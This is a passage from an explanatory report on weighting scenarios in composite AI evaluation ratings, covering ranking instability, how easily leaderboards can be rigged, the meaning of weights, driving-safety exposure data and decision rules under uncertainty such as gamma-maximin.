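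Arrow's theorem doesn't quantify how much real rankings move, so Zhang and Hardt devised their own measures. They examined 18 existing benchmarks. Most were tests of general ability, but one was HELM's set of robustness results.

They define *diversity* as how much the order of the models differs between tasks. It is 0 when every task gives the same order and 1 when the orders look random. *Sensitivity* is how far the overall ranking moves after a change that ought to be irrelevant. They measure it both as the share of model pairs that switch places and as the largest move by any one model, divided by the largest possible move.

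For the 11 benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models on their own, then searched the other four-fifths for the group whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one of these top models could move by at least half the length of the ranking. In one benchmark of image generators, 40% of the pairs could switch order.

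The other seven benchmarks average scores, so adding models doesn't change the order. For these, Zhang and Hardt replaced part of each task's answer key with random answers. If half of a task's key is random, the expected gap between any two models on that task shrinks by half, but the better model stays ahead. When scores are averaged, this has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight, so the experiment was also a search for the weights that would disturb the ranking most.

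The results varied widely. GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search could reverse 11% of its pairs. The first Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six less similar tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54% of its pairs. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about −0.08, which means the old and new rankings were almost unrelated.

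Such an extreme result required almost eliminating some tasks. When every task had to keep at least half of its answer key, the search could reverse only 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, though one of the 100 models still moved about 45 places.

The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across the win-rate benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt conclude that benchmarks become less stable as they become more diverse. They also included artificial benchmarks with identical tasks and with random scores, which lie at the two extremes and probably strengthen the correlations.

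Part of the trade-off is unavoidable. If all tasks put the models in the same order, the ranking is stable, but most of the tasks are redundant for ranking. We should expect some instability in a rating that covers both ordinary use and hostile pressure, because it is meant to test different strengths.

However, Zhang and Hardt's measure of diversity doesn't separate useful disagreement from noise. Two scenarios may rank systems differently because they test different abilities, or because each has only 20 tasks and the results are mostly luck. Adding tasks would reduce only the disagreement caused by luck, so evaluators may be able to improve stability without making their scenarios more alike.

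### How many tasks a developer would have to rig

Mean win rate looks better when developers try to cheat. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, and Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated the smallest number of tasks that would put a given model in first place. They repeated the calculation for every model on two general benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks) and HELM's version of MMLU (22 models and 57 subjects). The median results were:

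| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 | MMLU, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

A rough example shows why win rates are harder to rig than raw scores. Suppose the leading model beats 95% of its rivals on an average task, and a middling model beats 50%. Rigging a task raises the middling model's win rate on it from about 50% to 100%, so it would need about 90% of the tasks rigged to catch up. Suppose also that the leader's average score is 70% and the middling model's is 45%. If rigging raises a score to 100%, each rigged task adds about 55 points, and the middling model would need only about 45% of the tasks rigged. The difference arises because the leader is close to the maximum win rate but well below the maximum score.

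Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first in half the tasks can't lose to another model, so 12 and 29 first places are the most any model would need to avoid a loss.

These calculations favour the developer by assuming that training on a task always produces a perfect score, never harms performance on other tasks, and provokes no response from rivals. They also assume that the developer picks the best possible set of tasks. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, leaked questions may bring only partial gains and may make a model worse elsewhere.

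The comparison between the rules also depends on the assumption that rigging produces perfect scores. Under mean win rate, a model gains nothing more on a task once it has passed the best rival, while under the arithmetic mean every extra point helps. If rigging in the example raised scores only to 75%, just above the best rival, the developer would need to rig about 83% of the tasks under the arithmetic mean and still about 90% under mean win rate. The advantage of win rates could be much smaller than the table suggests if cheating is less effective.

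The medians also describe typical models, which start far behind, while the models most worth rigging tasks for are already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean if someone rigged at most five tasks, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. By this count, mean win rate is still harder to rig than the arithmetic mean, but it is no longer the hardest rule to rig.

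Finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection, because standard software found exact answers for both benchmarks.

A developer can also influence a leaderboard based on win rates by entering weak copies. This requires no access to the test questions, and on an open leaderboard it may take little effort. The 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, so several related entries from one developer would hardly stand out. The best rule depends partly on what outsiders can influence. Win rates have a real advantage if the questions are public but the evaluator decides which systems take part. A mean of fixed scores is safer if the questions are secret but anyone can enter a system.

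An evaluator who needs win rates because the scales differ could also calculate them against a fixed panel of reference systems. Each system's result would then depend only on its own scores and the panel's, so entering copies of C would not help C. As with fixed reference points for scores, the evaluator could choose the panel before anyone submitted a system.

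## What should a scenario weight stand for, and who sets it?

A weight of 0.3 on hostile pressure could mean that attacks make up 30% of a system's use. It could also mean that failures under attack are especially harmful, that some group is particularly worried about them, or that the testers trust their attack test more than their others. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a rating that mixes them can easily count the same thing twice.

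### Four meanings of a weight

A scenario's weight can stand for *likelihood*, the share of tasks that will arise in that scenario, or for *harm*, how much damage a failure does there compared with other scenarios. The EU's AI Act uses both ideas in its definition of risk, which Tamponi and colleagues summarise as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

A weight can also represent *concern*, or how much a group cares about a scenario. Concern can go beyond measurable harm. Patients might mind a leaked diagnosis far more than a missed appointment, even if neither costs them money. But when survey respondents rate how "important" a scenario is, they will probably also consider how often it happens and how bad it would be, so their ratings already partly reflect likelihood and harm.

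Finally, a weight can express *trust* in the test. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by AI capacity, bases its weights on how comprehensive each data source is. Euro NCAP's 80/10/10 split is also partly due to doubts about whether laboratories can repeat the newer tests.

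Giving noisy measurements less weight makes sense when they all measure the same thing, such as several readings of one patient's temperature, but scenarios measure different things. If testers halve the weight on hostile pressure because their attack test is noisy, attacks count for less in the rating even though nobody has shown that they are less serious. Running more attack tasks or publishing a margin of error would be better.

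### Likelihood times cost

Suppose a buyer expects 80% of tasks to be ordinary use, 10% to have degraded input, 5% to come from an unfamiliar setting and 5% to involve hostile pressure. The buyer also estimates the loss from a failure at 1 unit in ordinary use, 2 with degraded input, 4 in an unfamiliar setting and 20 under hostile pressure.

Multiplying each likelihood by its cost gives 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 and 1.00. These add up to 2.20, so the buyer divides each by 2.20 to get weights that sum to 1. The table compares the result with some alternatives, with weights rounded to two decimal places:

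| Weights based on | Ordinary use | Degraded input | Unfamiliar setting | Hostile pressure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 85.5 |
| Cost of a failure | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 42.9 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| Likelihood × cost | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Likelihood × cost × cost | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 35.0 | 59.3 | 52.4 |

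A ranks first if the weights represent likelihood, B if they represent cost, and C if they represent the product of the two. The last row shows the result if the buyer counts cost twice, which could easily happen. A designer might ask security experts how important each scenario is, and they would answer with both likelihood and damage in mind. If the designer then multiplied their answers by the cost of a failure, hostile pressure would get 91% of the weight and B would rank first.

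C's win also depends on the buyer's estimate that a failure under attack costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one. If the other numbers stay the same, A leads when that multiple is below 10, C leads between 10 and 25, and B leads above 25.

### When the product represents expected loss

The expected loss per task is the sum, over the scenarios, of likelihood × cost × failure rate. It is 0.80 units for A, 0.72 for B and 0.70 for C. The composite scores in the third row of the table carry the same information, since

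composite score = 100 × (1 − expected loss ÷ 2.20).

This works because a score of 98 means that the system fails 2% of its tasks. More generally, the loss in each scenario has to be proportional to 100 minus the score. Marks from a panel of judges may not meet this condition, because going from 4 out of 10 to 6 might prevent much more harm than going from 8 to 10. Normalising each column by its range can also break the proportionality. With the same weights, C then scores 59.5, A 54.5 and B 50.0, so A moves ahead of B even though A's expected loss is still higher.

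The average failure in a scenario also has to cost the same for every system. If A fails under attack by shutting down, while B fails by handing over customer records, a cost of 20 can't be right for both. Costs also have to be additive, so that 20 ordinary failures are as bad as one successful attack, which is doubtful if a single attack could bankrupt the company.

The scenarios should also cover all expected use without overlapping. An attack in an unfamiliar setting belongs in two of the table's columns, so the buyer could count its harm twice. Road-safety researchers have the same problem, since another car can cut in while the car ahead is braking. In *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos therefore treat the sum of the risks from individual scenarios as an upper limit on the total risk.

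### Measuring likelihood on the road

Scenario likelihoods can be estimated from field data, as in automated driving. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings of 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times. The 63 hours of recordings include 1,300 cases of the car ahead braking, 297 of another car cutting in, and 291 of the driver approaching a slower car. Dividing each count by the hours driven gives the scenario's *exposure*, or how often a driver meets it.

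They then simulated how a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, would cope with such situations. A simulated human driver could take over in an emergency. Multiplying the exposure by the probability of a moderate or worse injury in each encounter gave the expected injuries per hour:

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Share of encounters | Injuries per million hours | Share of injuries |
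|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 69% | 5.7 | 25% |
| Another car cuts in | 4.71 | 16% | 17.5 | 75% |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.62 | 15% | 0.0008 | below 0.01% |

The most common scenario was not the most dangerous. A cut-in was about 13 times as likely to cause an injury as a braking car, mainly because the human driver could rarely prevent the harm. The driver could almost always prevent it when the car approached a slower one, but the estimate for that scenario is very uncertain, and the risk was much higher when the simulated driver could see only 60 metres ahead.

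The weight should combine only the exposure and the harm done by a typical crash. Using the last column as the weights would be another case of double counting, because the injury figures already include how often this particular system crashed. Its crashes would count once in its crash score and again in the weight.

Exposure data also have to match the conditions in which people will use the system. De Gelder and colleagues' drivers followed a single route, in daylight and good weather. The number of encounters varied more from hour to hour than a constant rate would produce, so the averages probably depend on the road, the driver and the time of day.

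Op den Camp and colleagues describe a larger collection of 6,316 cut-ins from over 110,000 km of European motorway driving. The German sample had 161 cut-ins in 2,500 km and the Dutch sample had 2,195 in 35,000 km, so both rates were about 6 per 100 km. Drivers in Germany seemed to leave a slightly larger gap when they cut in, but the researchers considered the German sample too small to support firm conclusions. So a data set may be big enough to show how often a scenario happens but too small to show how severe it usually is.

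A more basic objection is that exposure depends partly on the system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes this point about de Gelder and colleagues' study, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that data from human drivers may not fit automated cars. For example, an automated car that leaves long gaps might invite more cut-ins. Similarly, records of how customers use a human help desk may be a poor guide to what they will type into a chatbot, especially if some of them try to break it.

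Likelihood also needs a unit. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of whether driving models act in line with their stated reasoning, records results ten times a second. A car that waits at a red light for 10 seconds produces 100 results, while 2 seconds of cruising produce 20. The benchmark therefore weights each metre of road equally, which keeps stationary cars from dominating the score. For a chatbot, the choice might be between users, conversations and messages. If attackers are 5% of users but each sends ten times as many messages as other users, they account for about 34% of messages. A buyer should choose the unit that the costs depend on.

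### Incident records

Incident records are cheaper than field studies and describe real failures, but they usually don't count the occasions when a failure could have happened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such records with a study by Kusano and colleagues, who divided the number of crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars by the 7.14 million miles the cars had driven and compared that rate with estimates for human drivers. Even that comparison is fair only if the roads and driving conditions are similar.

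The fictional systems show why raw counts make poor weights. In 1,000 tasks distributed according to the buyer's likelihoods, A would fail about 16 times in ordinary use, 14 with degraded input, 14 in unfamiliar settings and 35 under hostile pressure. Hostile pressure accounts for 44% of A's failures but only 5% of its tasks. It accounts for only about 9% of the failures of B, which fails more often in ordinary use.

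If testers used A's failures to set the weights, B would come first with 65.9, followed by C with 65.2 and A with 61.1. If they used B's failures, A would come first with 88.9 and B last with 74.7. A and B each score higher when the weights are based on the other's failures, because weights based on a system's own failures count its weaknesses most heavily. A buyer who sets weights using incidents from the system already in use therefore favours new systems with different weaknesses, whether or not they are better overall.

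The weight also depends on which incidents are counted. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) finds that the rate of a given crash scenario can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between fatal and non-fatal crashes. A plain count of crashes therefore mostly reflects minor ones. A count of only fatal crashes already accounts for severity, so multiplying it by a cost of death would be inconsistent if the counts for other scenarios include all crashes.

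### Asking experts

Without field data, designers usually ask experts to set the weights. In *budget allocation*, each expert divides 100 points among the scenarios. This is quick, but experts may spread the points too evenly, and may give a threat more points in total if the designer lists it as two scenarios.

In *pairwise comparison*, the expert considers two scenarios at a time and judges how many times as important one is as the other. Business Today's *Converting ratings into importance weights* explains that n scenarios form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so four scenarios need six judgements and ten need 45. To get the weights, the designer takes the geometric mean of each scenario's ratios to all the scenarios, including a ratio of 1 to itself, and rescales the means to sum to 1.

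The extra judgements can reveal contradictions. An expert who considers hostile pressure five times as important as an unfamiliar setting, and an unfamiliar setting twice as important as degraded input, should consider hostile pressure ten times as important as degraded input. But the best-known version, Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, caps ratios at 9. Someone who believed that failures cost 1, 2, 4 and 20 units would have to enter 9 for two of the six pairs, and the method would turn the 20 into about 13. With the buyer's likelihoods, C would still win with 71.7, but A would move from last place to second, with 69.6 against B's 69.0.

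In a *repeated survey*, often called the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. This prevents the most senior person from dominating the discussion. But the answers may converge because people dislike being the exception, and the one expert who knows about a new kind of attack may give way to a majority who don't.

Evidence from car safety suggests that individual judgements can be unreliable. Under ISO 26262, a standard for faults in car electronics, experts classify a hazard by exposure, severity and how hard it is for a driver to control, then add up the levels. De Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which the ratings had low reliability even when the same people repeated them.

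One level in ISO 26262 corresponds to roughly a factor of ten, so adding levels roughly multiplies the underlying quantities. That may be precise enough to pick out the worst hazards, but not to choose between A, B and C, because each can rank first as the cost of a successful attack rises from just under 10 to just over 25.

### Are equal weights neutral?

Because of these difficulties, many designers give everything the same weight. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* defends this choice for an index of 166 indicators, arguing that unequal weights would bring in subjective opinion. Equal weights are also easy to understand and check, they don't imply precision that nobody has, and a designer can't adjust them after seeing the ranking.

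But 57 of the indicators in the same index are about the environment, so the environment gets 34% of the weight. The designers call this an "embedded weight" and acknowledge that it depends only on how many indicators each topic has. *Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI)*, which measures access to public transport, rejects equal weighting for this reason. Duplicating the hostile scenario in the fictional table shifted the weights in the same way.

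With the buyer's likelihoods of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, equal weights also imply relative failure costs of 1, 8, 16 and 16, because only then is likelihood × cost the same in every scenario. There is no obvious reason to think a failure caused by a typing error costs eight times as much as an ordinary one. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how likely the scenarios are, or when the weights must be set before anyone can collect evidence. But they still need a justification, which must also cover how the designer divided up the scenarios.

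### Why a weight differs from real influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that in a weighted mean, the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange between scores. With the buyer's likelihood weights, an extra point under hostile pressure makes up for losing only 1/16 of a point in ordinary use. With the likelihood × cost weights, it makes up for losing 1.25 points. Many readers will misread a weight of 25% as meaning that a scenario determines a quarter of the result.

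How much a scenario affects the ranking also depends on how far apart the systems' scores are. Suppose every system scores between 95 and 97 in a scenario with a weight of 0.5, and between 20 and 80 in a scenario with a weight of 0.1. The first scenario can separate two systems by at most 1 point in the weighted total, and the second by up to 6.

Correlations between scores also affect how much each one counts. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. The three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. Differences in teaching scores account for 66% of the variation in the overall score, and differences in publications for only 23%. (The three percentages total more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap.)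 A researcher might reasonably complain that publications count for much less than a third.

In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in published indices. They estimated how much each index's variation would shrink, on average, if one component stayed constant. They then rescaled these estimates to sum to 1 for comparison with the stated weights.

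One of these was the Resource Governance Index, which rated how openly 58 countries managed their oil, gas and mining. Its makers considered reporting practices twice as important as each of the other three components, so they gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. But the influence of reporting practices was only 0.303, barely more than the 0.276 for safeguards and quality controls. Countries that did well on any one component also tended to do well on each of the others.

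Becker and colleagues then searched for weights that would produce the intended influence, but the weights they found included −0.46 for safeguards and quality controls. When they ruled out negative weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices, whose influence was still only 0.372.

In the Good Country Index, seven components each had a weight of 1/7, or about 0.143, but their influence on the overall result differed. Culture had an influence of 0.235, and international peace and security had 0.017. Countries that did well on peace and security tended to do worse on the other six components, so a good peace and security score barely affected the overall result.

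The fictional table shows a more extreme version. With equal weights, hostile pressure counts for a quarter of the composite score. The composite scores rank the systems A, C, B, the reverse of their order under hostile pressure, so B comes last even though it copes best with attacks.

A mismatch between a scenario's weight and its influence doesn't by itself mean that designers should adjust the weights. Becker and colleagues advise against applying their adjusted weights blindly. If the weights represent likelihood × cost, adjusting them would be a mistake, because the composite score would no longer reflect expected loss. A scenario in which all the systems do equally well shouldn't influence a buyer's choice between them, however common or costly it is. The mismatch is a problem mainly when designers choose weights to express importance, or tell readers that a scenario "counts for a quarter"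 without explaining what that means.

### Who should set the weights?

Evaluators usually set the weights themselves. *SafeBench* (2022), a test of automated driving, gave the collision rate five times the weight of each of the other safety measures. Weighting a criterion like this takes the same kind of judgement as weighting a scenario. Evaluators know the tests best and can fix the weights before seeing any results, and a single set of weights lets everyone compare the same scores. However, they may know little about how often each scenario arises in a particular hospital or bank, and they don't bear the consequences of failures there.

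*Regulators* have a better claim to decide which harms society should take most seriously, because they are publicly accountable. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) say in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that road authorities want safety assessments they can explain to politicians and the public. This is a good reason to base weights on risk. Campello and colleagues report that the European Commission also asks for ethical, scientific or legal arguments for the weights chosen in composite indices. But a regulator that covers many industries can't choose one set of likelihoods that suits all of them.

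*Deployers*, the organisations that put a system to use, often have the best data on their own users. A bank can look up how many of its customers' messages are fraudulent. But much of the harm from a failure may fall on other people. Suppose a failure under attack costs 20 units in total, of which the bank pays 5 and its customers pay the rest. If the bank bases the weights on its own costs, A comes first with 81.0, ahead of C with 77.6 and B with 72.1, but A comes last if the weights reflect the full cost.

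That is the best argument for involving the *people affected*. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes that the OECD's Better Life Index asks individuals to rate aspects of life for themselves. An evaluator could similarly ask customers or patients to rate failures. Their answers will differ, and averaging them could hide the views of a small group that suffers most of the harm. Customers and patients are also unlikely to know how often attacks happen, so it makes more sense to ask them how bad a failure would be than to ask for a complete set of weights.

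Each of these groups could supply a different part of the rating. Deployers could estimate how likely each scenario is, with someone independent checking their data. The people affected could help estimate how bad a failure in each one would be, and regulators could set minimum values for harms to others. Evaluators would be responsible for the scores and their margins of error.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a method that similarly separates the tolerable rate of harm at each level of severity, the exposure to each type of scenario, and the estimated likelihood of each specific version of a scenario. If an AI rating kept its inputs separate in this way, a buyer who disagreed with the cost of 20 for a successful attack could change that number and recalculate the result. A buyer given only the final weight of 0.45 would have to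 guess what had gone into it.

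## What can be done when nobody knows how likely the scenarios are?

The buyer who weighted scenarios by likelihood and cost assumed that 5% of tasks would involve an attack. For a new AI product, that number may be little more than a guess, and the buyer's colleagues may guess differently. The group could treat all the scenarios as equally likely, use a rule that needs no probabilities, or work with a range of probabilities. They could also work out how far off the 5% would have to be before they should buy a different system.

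### Frequencies, estimates and deep uncertainty

A bank that has logged a million customer messages knows roughly how often each kind arrives, and it can use those frequencies in a weighted mean if next year's messages will be similar. A company that has run only a small pilot has a rough estimate, such as "between 2% and 10% of messages are attacks". Under *deep uncertainty*, decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the scenarios are. McPhail and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers disagreement about how a system works and which outcomes matter. They note that decision-makers facing deep uncertainty can list plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood.

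Some theorists doubt that probabilities are ever missing. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from "unmeasurable uncertainties". *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a reply to him that observers could infer numerical probabilities from a person's choices if those choices met certain constraints, and that perhaps all of Knight's uncertainty would then become measurable. But probabilities inferred from a buyer's choices would describe what the buyer believes about attacks, which may have little to do with how often attacks happen. A committee whose members disagree may not have a single set of beliefs to infer.

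Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are matters most when it changes the choice. Geressu and colleagues make this point about the Tanzanian reservoirs they studied, where different groups of climate scenarios led to different designs. Analysts who trust different scenarios will therefore recommend building different things.

### Why likelihoods are hard to estimate for AI systems

One difficulty is that people change how they use a system. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, describes this problem in software that searches for good prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. Such software usually tests prompts on one mix of inputs, and the prompts that score best often do poorly in other settings.

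The mix of questions can also affect scores much more on one test than on another. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) divided 19 language-model benchmarks into groups of similar questions, then removed questions from the over-represented groups. Accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These results show how sensitive scores are to the mix, but not how quickly the mix changes in real use.

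Attackers are harder to predict because they respond to the system they face. The usual methods assume *act-state independence*, which means that the choice someone makes does not affect which state of the world occurs (Troffaes, 2007, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*). Rain meets this condition because it does not depend on which umbrella a person buys, but attacks may depend on which AI system is chosen.

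Suppose the three other scenarios share the remaining weight equally. If 10% of tasks are hostile, A beats B by 79.8 to 70.6, and if 30% are hostile, A still wins by 68.7 to 67.8. But attackers might find A easy to break and mostly give up on B, so that 30% of A's tasks are hostile but only 10% of B's. B would then win by 70.6 to 68.7. A buyer who assumed the same percentage for both systems, whether 10% or 30%, would still choose A.

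Severe failures are also too rare to count reliably. If a tester sees none in 3,000 independent sessions, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a month would have about 1,000 severe failures monthly. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in training models to resist attacks. Averaging over all attack examples can underweight rare, highly damaging ones, which are often the most informative.

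### Treating unknown scenarios as equally likely

Laplace's rule, which counts all scenarios as equally likely, has a stronger defence than simplicity. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, argues that it follows from two of the axioms behind expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. Someone who accepts those axioms and knows all the possible scenarios, but nothing about how plausible they are, has to act as if they were equally likely.

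Both conditions are hard to meet in AI testing. Evaluators cannot list every kind of attack, and they usually know something about how common the scenarios are, which equal weights would ignore. For example, a buyer may be quite sure that most customers are honest but unable to say whether attackers make up 1% or 10% of the rest.

The best-known objection to weighting all scenarios equally (Laplace's rule) is that the result depends on how finely the tester divides them. When the tester split hostile pressure into two identical columns, B moved from last place to first under equal weighting. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, accepts the problem but argues that it should not count against Laplace's rule in particular, because every plausible alternative shares it.

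To keep the division into states from being arbitrary, Gustafsson considers treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. For AI tests, two attacks would count separately if any conceivable system could resist one and not the other, which is true of almost any two attacks. He admits that the number of states would probably become very large. Equal weights would then favour whichever kind of scenario had the most variants.

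### Rules that need no probabilities

The worst score, Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst scores, and the largest regret can all be calculated without estimating likelihoods, but they also leave out any estimate that is available. Suppose the buyer learns that only 1% of tasks are hostile and the rest are spread evenly over the other scenarios. A would complete 84.8% of all tasks and B 71.9%, but B would still rank first by worst score.

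Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by asking which basic requirements each one meets. The 1954 version of his study has ten requirements. Laplace's rule and the three others all meet six of them, including the requirement that a system scoring higher in every scenario ranks higher. They differ on the other four:

| Requirement | Laplace | Worst score | Hurwicz | Largest regret |
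|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a system does not change the order of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same number of points to every system's score in one scenario does not change the order | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting a scenario into identical copies does not change the order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing at random between two tied systems is no worse than choosing either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

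Testers could easily run into a case where the second requirement matters. Suppose they make the unfamiliar setting harder and every system loses 40 points there. The gaps between the systems stay the same, so the order by mean or regret does too. But the worst scores become 30 for A, 26 for B and 20 for C, which moves A from last place to first in the ranking by worst score.

No rule can meet all ten requirements. Laplace's rule is the only one that produces a complete ranking, ignores the labels on systems and scenarios, ranks one system above another if it scores higher in every scenario, and meets the first two requirements in the table. Any rule that met all ten would therefore have to be Laplace's rule, but Laplace's rule fails one of them because splitting a scenario can change its ranking.

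Gustafsson proves a similar result with a short example. Two new fictional systems, G and H, face two scenarios, and nobody has any idea which is likelier. G scores 80 and 60, and H scores 60 and 80, so they should tie. The testers then split the second scenario into two identical copies and add system J:

| System | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2, first copy | Scenario 2, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
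| G | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| H | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| J | 80 | 80 | 60 |

If neither splitting a scenario nor adding a system affects the ranking, G and H still tie. H and J have the same three scores in a different order, so they should tie as well, which means G must tie with J. But J scores 20 points more than G in one column and the same in the others, so J dominates G and the assumptions can't all hold.

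An evaluator who remembers the split might object to the tie between H and J, since each copy is only part of an original scenario and may be less likely than a whole one. The objection is sensible, but it relies on knowing something about likelihood. Evaluators often do, so a method that lets them use that knowledge seems better.

### Using a range of probabilities

A range lets people state what they know without pretending to know more. Suppose the buyer's experts agree that hostile pressure should have a weight between 0.10 and 0.35, and that the other three scenarios should share the rest equally. To keep the example simple, all failures cost the same, so the weights are just likelihoods. At the two ends of the range, the expected scores are:

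| Weight on hostile pressure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79.80 | 70.60 | 74.00 |
| 0.35 | 65.97 | 67.10 | 67.33 |

There are two common ways to choose from such a table. *Gamma-maximin* finds each system's lowest expected score anywhere in the range and picks the system for which that number is highest:

gamma-maximin score = lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ over all permitted weightings.

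All three systems do worst under hostile pressure, so their lowest expected scores are in the bottom row. C has the highest of these, so it ranks first.

Under *E-admissibility*, the buyer keeps every system that has the highest expected score under at least one permitted weighting. A is best when the weight on hostile pressure is below about 0.30, and C is best from about 0.30 to 0.35. B is never best, so the buyer can drop it and choose between A and C on other grounds, such as price.

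The two tests treat disagreement differently. If one expert favours a weight of 0.10 and another favours 0.35, averaging gives 0.225, and A beats C by 72.9 to 70.7. E-admissibility keeps both A and C, so the buyer can see that the experts' disagreement affects the choice. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both tests give the same answer as ordinary expected utility once the range shrinks to a single probability.

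At the other extreme, when people permit every possible weighting, Troffaes notes that gamma-maximin becomes the ordinary worst-score rule. He also shows that it can choose an option that is never the best. In his example, a coin has a probability of heads between 28% and 70%, and these are four of the six bets on offer:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
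| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Gamma-maximin picks bet 5 because that bet always pays 2.35. But bet 2 has a higher expected payment if the probability of heads is below about 41%, and bet 3 has a higher one if it is above 35%, so bet 2 or bet 3 is better than bet 5 whatever the true probability is. E-admissibility therefore rejects bet 5 and keeps bets 1, 2 and 3.

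Someone who doesn't know the probability can still do better than bet 5 by picking bet 2 one time in five and bet 3 the other four times. The expected payment is then 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A company could do something similar by sending each task at random to one of two AI systems, if it can afford to run both.

Still, bet 5 is an understandable choice for someone who needs at least 2.30. Troffaes considers gamma-maximin suitable for people who are interested only in the most pessimistic solution. He also mentions Seidenfeld's argument against using it for a sequence of decisions. In practice, E-admissibility may leave a buyer with several systems and no way to choose between them.

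Both tests depend on the range, and gamma-maximin can be very sensitive to one end of it. In the example, the lower limit of 0.10 has no effect on the cautious choice, but the upper limit does. A would win with an upper limit of 0.25, and B would win with 0.40, scoring 66.4 to C's 66.0. With the original limit of 0.35, C leads B by only 0.23 points, far less than the sampling error of a test with 50 tasks per scenario.

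The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the other scenarios share the remaining weight equally. If the experts allowed any division of that weight, the worst case would be a weight of 0.35 on hostile pressure and 0.65 on the unfamiliar setting. The lowest expected scores would be 63.2 for B, 57.3 for A and 56.5 for C. B, which is never best under equal sharing, would become the cautious choice, and all three systems would be E-admissible. Experts therefore need to give ranges for every scenario, even if they disagree only about hostile pressure.

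### The worst average near a reference weighting

Sometimes a buyer has one reasonable set of weights and wants protection in case it is somewhat wrong. *Distributionally robust evaluation* takes the worst average over all weightings close to this reference. If v is the reference weighting, the calculation is:

robust score = lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ over all weightings w for which distance(w, v) ≤ ρ.

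This is gamma-maximin with a particular set of permitted weightings. The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the *radius*, the greatest distance that the weights may move from the reference. Its practical meaning depends on how people measure distance. One of the simplest measures is *total variation*:

distance(w, v) = ½ × (|w₁ − v₁| + |w₂ − v₂| + |w₃ − v₃| + |w₄ − v₄|).

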